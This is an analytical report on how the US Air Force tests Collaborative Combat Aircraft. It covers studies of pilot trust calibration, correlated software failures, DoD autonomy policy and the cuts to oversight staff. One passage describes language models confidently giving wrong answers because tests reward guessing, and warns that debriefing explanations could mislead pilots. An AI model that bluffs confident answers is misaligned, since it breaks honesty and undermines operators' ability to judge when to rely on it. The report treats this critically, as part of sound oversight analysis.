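Researchers can ask people how much they trust a system or watch how they use it. The useful measures of calibration are the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts and the share of correct ones that the person rejects. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and zero on the second. Researchers can't tell good judgement from blind acceptance by looking at a trust rating or a plain count of accepted recommendations.

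In DARPA's ACE programme, which flew the X-62A dogfights, a team led by the company SoarTech modelled pilots' trust from physiological data and from how the pilots interacted with the system. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, the next step was to compare that trust with what the dogfighting algorithms could do. This comparison would show whether the pilots trusted the algorithms as much as their capabilities justified.

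*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports a later experiment with ACE funding. Pilots flew in live combat manoeuvres while AI control of the aircraft was simulated. The researchers tracked the pilots' gaze, head position, workload, trust and performance on other combat tasks. An aid that guided the pilots' attention improved task performance, lowered workload and raised trust. Higher trust, however, is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before.

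In the published experiment closest to a CCA mission, 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience used an F-16 simulator to direct four simulated CCAs against enemy air defences (Scielzo and Lin, 2025, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*). Each mission contained five radar contacts, some real targets and some decoys. A cockpit tablet combined the CCAs' sensor data into a confidence score for each contact, and participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. The experimenters secretly made some scores misleading, but participants could check a score against the data from individual aircraft.

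Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout. Trust averaged 3.82 in missions with good or initially good recommendations and 2.37 in the others. Participants followed the recommendations less often when the advice was bad, as people with well-calibrated trust should. They still identified fewer contacts correctly in those missions, so their caution did not fully offset the bad advice.

Participants' ratings during the missions had no significant relationship with how often they followed the advice. Scores on a longer questionnaire after each mission had a correlation of 0.48 with compliance, and so explained only about 23% of its variation. These figures may be too precise, because the calculation treats each person's several missions as if they came from different people.

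Scielzo and Lin also conclude that early accuracy "anchored" trust, which then changed little when the advice got better or worse. This would matter a great deal if a CCA performed well on the way to a fight and badly once the fight started. But the evidence is shaky because the paper describes its design inconsistently. In the results section, the third mission has three good recommendations followed by two bad ones, and the fourth has only bad ones. In the table of conditions, the third mission is entirely bad, and the fourth has two good recommendations followed by three bad ones. Participants also learned the truth after every decision, which a pilot in combat often would not. Both researchers work for CAE, a simulation and training company that paid for the study.

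*Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same line of research, used simulated rescue drones whose route recommendations switched between good and poor every three minutes. It classed behaviour as accepting a recommendation unread, checking it first or rejecting it, and tried to infer trust from eye movements. The researchers excluded six people whose reported trust varied too little. That makes sense for building a model of changing trust, but a calibration study needs to identify people whose trust stays the same when the quality of the advice changes.

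### Operational airmen and the Experimental Operations Unit

The Air Force mainly addresses the trust problem by giving operators practice with the aircraft. Its Experimental Operations Unit, based at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, develops tactics for CCAs and has ordinary operators use the aircraft early. In April 2026 the unit flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, said in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that a warfighter, "not an engineer or test pilot", controlled every sortie.

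The airmen worked from the ground, using a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the automatic taxi and takeoff, and send new orders in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. They also loaded and unloaded weapons and helped maintain the aircraft, with a handful of maintainers who had trained for only a few days. The exercise was therefore a good trial of whether a small team could run a CCA from a basic airfield, but it couldn't show how a fighter pilot would divide attention between a CCA and an enemy.

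A second exercise followed at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada from 20 to 24 July, according to the Air Force (TWZ, *Fury Loyal Wingman Arrives At Creech AFB For Agile Combat Deployment Trials*, 2026). The unit flew simulated scenarios and worked with crewed aircraft in the local airspace. Jensen told MeriTalk that the aim was to operate "outside of a traditional test environment". On 3 December, the Air Force confirmed that CCAs had left Creech for Emerald Flag, their first large-force exercise. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that flight trackers showed two aircraft of each type landing in Florida. The unit's director of operations had said in September that such events would build "intangibles like trust in the CCA".

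The case for early use is strong. Operators notice problems that engineers miss, such as a confusing display or an order that takes too long to enter, and these are cheaper to fix before hundreds of aircraft are in service. Colonel Helfrich argued after the April exercise that an "85% solution" in use today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives, though the 85% is a figure of speech, not a measured success rate. Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall also favours simulations and exercises, and said that people must "accumulate a basis for trust over time" (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

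Pilots can come to trust software more as they grow familiar with it, even if it has become no more reliable. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports from an Air Force panel that pilots at first demanded as much information and detailed control as possible, but asked for less after many repetitions, especially in simulators. They may have learned which data they could safely ignore, or they may have become complacent. No one could tell which from the pilots' requests alone, but trainers could find out by inserting software errors into simulated missions without warning and counting how many the pilots catch.

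Experience with a tool may not be enough to correct a mistaken impression of it. In METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster. Programming is very different from air combat, and the tools have improved greatly since, but the programmers misjudged the tools' effect on their own work, which they knew well.

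Frequent updates make it harder for pilots to judge how far to rely on the aircraft. Jensen hopes to fly, report a fault and have improved software the next day, but a pilot's trust would then rest on experience with earlier versions. An update that improved most manoeuvres but worsened one could surprise the most experienced pilots, who would have the least reason to check.

### When every aircraft makes the same mistake

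In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly all at once across a force. A human wingman's bad habit, by contrast, usually affects one aircraft. They add that some machine decisions may be too fast or too remote for a person to supervise.

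Suppose each of four CCAs has a 5% chance of misreading one kind of jamming. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong together about once in 160,000 cases (0.05⁴). If they run the same software trained on nearly the same data, all four could be wrong together as often as once in 20. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, so a test that measured only the failure rate per aircraft would miss the difference.

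Agreement among the aircraft can also mislead the pilot. Suppose a contact is equally likely to be a target or a decoy, and each CCA classifies it correctly 90% of the time. If four aircraft whose errors are independent all label it a target, the odds that it is one are 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1. If all four repeat the same calculation, the odds are still 9 to 1, but a pilot who sees four matching labels could easily take them for four separate confirmations.

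The risk that aircraft running the same software will fail together became a more practical concern in November 2026, when *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Shield AI's Hivemind had flown CCAs together in formation and through beyond-visual-range tactics. Real aircraft would not fail exactly together, because they see a target from different angles. Using software from two vendors would reduce the risk further, unless both had trained or tested it on the same faulty simulator. Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can fix the whole fleet.

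### Confident explanations and the dispute over autonomous weapons

The Experimental Operations Unit wants pilots to be able to question the software after a flight, as they question one another. Jensen told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* that he wants a large language model to explain what the autonomy did at a given moment and why. Such explanations could help pilots judge when to rely on the software by showing them which situations cause it trouble. They could also mislead pilots, because language models often give wrong answers confidently. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests encourage this. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing never lowers a model's score. A debriefing tool would need to tie each explanation to the aircraft's recorded data, or pilots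 might trust a plausible explanation that doesn't match the real reason for the software's decision.

The reliability of such models became a public dispute in February 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in a statement that frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models) were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He accepted that these weapons might eventually be critical to national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. In the meantime, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models in such weapons.

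The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court. The dispute was largely about who should set the limits on the models' use, and the Pentagon offered no evidence in its reply that they were reliable enough.

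The dispute was about general-purpose models, not the flight software of CCAs. A small network trained only to fly intercepts could be far more or far less reliable at that task than a language model, and Amodei's statement is not evidence for either possibility.

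## Who decides that the testing is sufficient

No single Pentagon official decides that a CCA has passed enough tests. Several offices answer narrower questions, such as whether the aircraft is safe to fly or whether a military unit can fight with it. Most can delay a flight or criticise the evidence, but few can keep the aircraft out of service.

### The approval chain

ExecutiveGov describes three kinds of CCA testing: developmental tests led by the vendors, independent assessments at Edwards Air Force Base, and operational evaluation by the Experimental Operations Unit. Formal approvals draw on this evidence. The table shows the Pentagon's usual arrangement for these approvals, which may differ in detail for CCAs.

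| Stage | Who judges | Main evidence | Power to stop fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor testing | The company | Its own simulations, ground tests and flights | Can hold back its product |
| Airworthiness | The Air Force's technical airworthiness authority | Engineering analysis and tests of one configuration | Can refuse permission to fly |
| Developmental testing | Air Force testers report, programme managers decide | Measurements against the design requirements | Testers can halt an unsafe test, managers can delay the programme |
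| Operational testing | A test organisation independent of the developer | Missions by ordinary units in realistic conditions | Reports its findings but has no veto |
| DOT&E oversight | The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation | Test plans and operational test data | Can reject a test plan and warn Congress, but has no veto |
| Senior review, for some autonomous weapons | Three senior Pentagon officials | Test results, safeguards and human control | Can refuse approval, subject to a waiver |
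| Production and fielding | The acquisition official in charge, then the command that will use the aircraft | All of the above, plus cost and urgency | Can stop or delay |

Airworthiness approval is the clearest veto, but it covers little. In February 2026, the Air Force began flying CCAs with inert weapons attached, to check the airframe's strength, aerodynamics and the fit between aircraft and weapon, according to ASDNews' *CCA Program Progresses Through Deliberate Weapons Integration Testing* (2026).

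Tactics are evaluated mainly in operational testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the traditional sequence. Developmental testers first check that an aircraft is safe to fly and meets its technical specifications, and they send it back to its designers if it fails. If it passes, operational testers assess whether representative crews can accomplish a mission with it in conditions close to combat.

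The Air Force normally gives that second job to its Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which neither develops nor buys aircraft. AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (2026) calls the Experimental Operations Unit's July exercise in Nevada "operational testing", but the unit also develops the tactics it tries out and promotes early use of the aircraft. A good exercise therefore can't replace an independent evaluation. Air Force Materiel Command's dated list of CCA milestones, which runs to late August 2026, includes exercises and a missile shot but no formal initial operational test.

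DOT&E supervises operational testing across the services. Congress created the office in 1983 to support weapons that work in combat "regardless of the competing acquisition priorities", in the words of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). For a major programme, the law bars the Pentagon from going beyond a limited first production run until operational testing is complete and DOT&E has reported to Congress, though the report doesn't have to be favourable. Services can also send equipment to units before the evaluation is finished. DOT&E published seven "early fielding" reports in fiscal 2025, including one on an F-22 upgrade.

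The office's strongest practical power is approving or rejecting test plans. In fiscal 2025 it approved 28 test strategies or master plans and rejected one because the programme lacked the resources to validate its simulations. It also approved 87 individual test plans. None of the approved documents names CCA, but three are listed only as classified plans.

### When a weapon needs senior review

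The January 2023 edition of DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires senior review of some weapons. Whether a weapon needs that review depends on who selects the target. An *autonomous* weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* one engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though its software may still find targets, rank them and time the shot. A drone can therefore fly itself and use machine learning throughout without being an autonomous weapon under the directive.

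A service needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before it begins formal development of an autonomous weapon. It needs a second approval before fielding the weapon, from the same officials except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers consider whether people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and whether realistic tests show that the weapon works as intended. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

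The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode, and some human-supervised defensive systems, from senior review. A CCA that fires only at aircraft a pilot has selected is therefore exempt. But the exemption depends on the design, so the Air Force's commitment to human authorisation would not be enough if the software also had a mode in which it could choose targets by itself.

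A pilot who approves an attack on a particular flight of four enemy aircraft has selected a specific group. A broader authorisation, such as approval to attack anything that matches a description, is harder to classify because it may cover aircraft that nobody has yet detected. The software would then select the targets, and the weapon would appear to meet the directive's definition of autonomous. The Air Force has not made clear publicly which kinds of authorisation a CCA will accept, and its materiel command's list of milestones does not include a senior review.

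The directive requires rigorous verification, validation and realistic operational testing even for semi-autonomous weapons that are exempt from the review. A later edition could change the definitions, and therefore whether CCAs are exempt.

### What the official guidance asks of testers

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI made of hand-written rules as "just software", for which ordinary test methods are adequate. Its new advice is for machine learning, and most of it doesn't apply if a CCA's mission autonomy contains no trained component. Because it is uncertain whether the software contains one, it is also uncertain how the software should be tested.

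For trained systems, the guidebook recommends involving testers from the start, while developers are still choosing requirements and training data. Testers can then object to a requirement that no affordable test could check. They can also influence the contract, which matters for CCAs because the Air Force buys mission autonomy as a separate product. A vendor may have little reason to hand over its training data or failed simulation runs if the contract doesn't require it.

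The guidebook also replaces the single large test with continuous evaluation. Testers collect evidence in early experiments, development and service, and use it to inform each decision. This suits software that changes often, but only if testers record which version produced each result. Otherwise the guidebook's long "campaign of learning" could combine results from different systems.

Formal methods, the guidebook's third main recommendation, are mathematical proofs about what software can do. As a simple illustration, suppose that one unit of a network calculates

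u = 3x − 2y

from two sensor readings, x and y, each between 0 and 1. The largest possible value of u is 3 and the smallest is −2. One short calculation therefore proves that u never exceeds a limit of 4, whatever the readings, which no number of test flights could do.

Proofs get harder as the network grows. Suppose the next unit subtracts from u another quantity that also depends on x and y. A simple method that treats the two quantities as unrelated will calculate too wide a range for the result, and may fail to prove a limit that the network never exceeds. Like runtime assurance, a proof covers only properties that someone can write down. The guidebook presents formal methods as a complement to physical testing.

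The first edition leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases. This is a significant omission for air combat, because reinforcement learning is the method behind the best-known dogfighting agents.

### Which of the 2023 gaps have closed

The National Academies study found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. DOT&E had not published formal AI guidance for the whole department, and the line between developmental and operational testing was unclear for AI. The Air Force also lacked a senior champion for AI testing with the authority and resources to change its practice. A DOT&E official told the study committee that the office had no established test designs for AI and had yet to answer "How much testing is enough?"

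The gap in testing guidance has largely closed. The 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, and DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Having guidance doesn't mean that testers follow it, and DOT&E now plans to overhaul its test policies and manuals again.

Officials have responded to the blurred line between the two kinds of testing mostly by trying to combine them. DOT&E wants to reduce, "if not eliminate", the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. In May 2026 Air Force Materiel Command announced that the Air Force Test Center was reorganising to shape combat systems earlier and deliver them faster. Combined testing requires fewer flights and gives evaluators more data, but it can weaken their independence if they rely on tests the contractor designed to show its product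 at its best.

The other two gaps are harder to assess. The X-62A flights and the CCA exercises have given the Air Force much more practice than it had in 2023, but the public record doesn't establish that it has a standard process. The record also doesn't show whether a senior champion with the recommended powers is in place.

The committee also agreed with DOT&E that any substantive update to an AI system capable of lethal effects should pass an operational test before fielding. It suggested that a short test, perhaps in a realistic simulation, could be enough. The rule would be demanding for CCAs, whose operators hope to receive improved software the day after they report a fault.

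### Whether CCA is under DOT&E oversight

CCA was one of 173 systems on DOT&E's oversight list on 30 September 2025. Its status may have since changed, as DOT&E's *Publications* page shows a newer list dated 14 May 2026. The annual report has no article on CCA. The fiscal year it covers ended about a month after the YFQ-42A's first flight, when there was little to evaluate.

Public sources do not establish which acquisition category CCA is in. A *major defense acquisition programme* exceeds a cost threshold set in law. The *middle tier of acquisition* is a faster route, meant to finish prototyping or fielding within five years, and programmes on it fall outside the major category even if they cost billions. The Air Force requested $996.5 million for CCA procurement and about $1.37 billion for research and development in fiscal 2027, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production*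 (2026).

DOT&E can list a programme for its cost, for the interest that Congress or the Pentagon takes in it, or for its military importance, and the list doesn't show which reason applied to CCA. The June 2026 contracts covered "engineering and manufacturing development", a phase of the conventional route for major programmes. But Colonel Helfrich had described the planned phase to Air & Space Forces Magazine as "EMD light", and the contracts' wording doesn't determine whether CCA is legally a major programme. If it is, the law bars full production before operational testing; otherwise, independent oversight depends much more on DOT&E's choice to keep CCA on its list.

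Being on the list does not guarantee adequate testing. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. The shortcomings included unrealistic ranges, poor simulations and test articles that differed from the equipment in service. None of the evaluations covered a CCA. The proportions were similar over the previous nine years, so the office's recent cuts do not explain them.

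### The cuts to DOT&E

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. The order cut the office from a reported 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended contractor support within seven days. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and promised better "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the move "reckless and damaging" and warned that a skeleton crew could not oversee critical programmes properly.

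In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Posts for air warfare fell from 14 to four, then rose to six. Defense News gives a higher starting figure of 126 authorised civilian posts, and neither account explains the difference.

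The number of programmes DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some had finished testing, merged or ended. Even so, based on GAO's count of DOT&E's civilian posts, the number of programmes per post rose from about 3.0 before the cuts to 3.8 after the partial recovery. The increase may be different for staff who follow individual programmes, because the count includes managers and cyber specialists.

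The numbers also do not measure expertise. DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, work in unfamiliar fields, or both. They reported gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which matters for any aircraft that must fight despite jamming. Access to test data was disrupted for about two months when a support contract was halted, and losing secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes. GAO concluded that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls had grown, but it did not identify any case of this happening.

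GAO was also concerned about middle-tier programmes. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Defense News, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. Action officers feared that the services could use the middle-tier route to avoid operational and live-fire testing. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier, classified and other programmes outside the major category, but it made no formal recommendation.

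The cuts also showed a limit to DOT&E's independence. Its director has a legal right to report to Congress, but the defense secretary could still remove most of the staff who gather the evidence for those reports.

### Buying before the evidence is in

Hegseth defended the wider policy in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is that a slow programme also endangers pilots, who must fight with older equipment while officials wait for better evidence. The U.S. Air Force briefing slides *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* state the policy more bluntly: "Schedule is sacred – Concurrency is expected". *Concurrency* means building an aircraft while still developing and testing it.

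GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) supports part of each side's case. Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, so Hegseth's complaint about delay is well founded. But 18 of 40 middle-tier programmes that began between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies at the outset, and GAO found that this hindered timely delivery. GAO recommended maturing the technology first or developing it separately, and the Pentagon agreed. These findings cover the Pentagon's programmes in general and do not show that CCA's technology is immature.

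The CCA dates support the critics' account of the sequence of events. The Air Force ordered production less than ten months after the YFQ-42A first flew and about four months after the first announced flights with mission autonomy. The first missile shot came a month after the order, and an F-22 pilot first controlled a prototype nearly four months after the order. The Air Force plans to choose its primary mission autonomy supplier about a year after ordering the aircraft. The public record contains no independent operational evaluation from before the order.

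The House Armed Services Committee also wanted full-scale production as soon as possible after "successful flight demonstrations", according to Defense Daily's *HASC Wants USAF to Lay Out Plan for Full-Scale Production*. A demonstration is much easier to pass than an operational test, because its organisers choose the conditions.

The Air Force can reasonably reply that buying an aircraft does not mean sending it to war. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) reports that Anduril's first production aircraft will support further testing before operational fielding, and the Congressional Research Service expects an operational capability only by the end of the decade. More aircraft would let testers fly more often and try the formations that matter in combat. Separate software contracts also let the Air Force reject a poor mission autonomy product without scrapping the airframes.

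The potential cost of this early commitment depends on the kind of fault that testing finds. If a fault appeared after the companies had built 60 aircraft, one software correction could fix all 60 for little more than the cost of fixing one. But if each aircraft needed a new $1 million part, the parts for those 60 would cost $60 million. A software correction might also require new hardware, such as a faster computer or another sensor, which a common interface standard can't supply.

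Buying early is therefore easier to defend for test aircraft than for a fleet that commanders expect to use immediately. Independent testers can still influence the choice of mission autonomy in 2027 and the later decision to declare a unit ready for combat, but they will need results from the software that the unit will fly and enough staff to analyse them in time.
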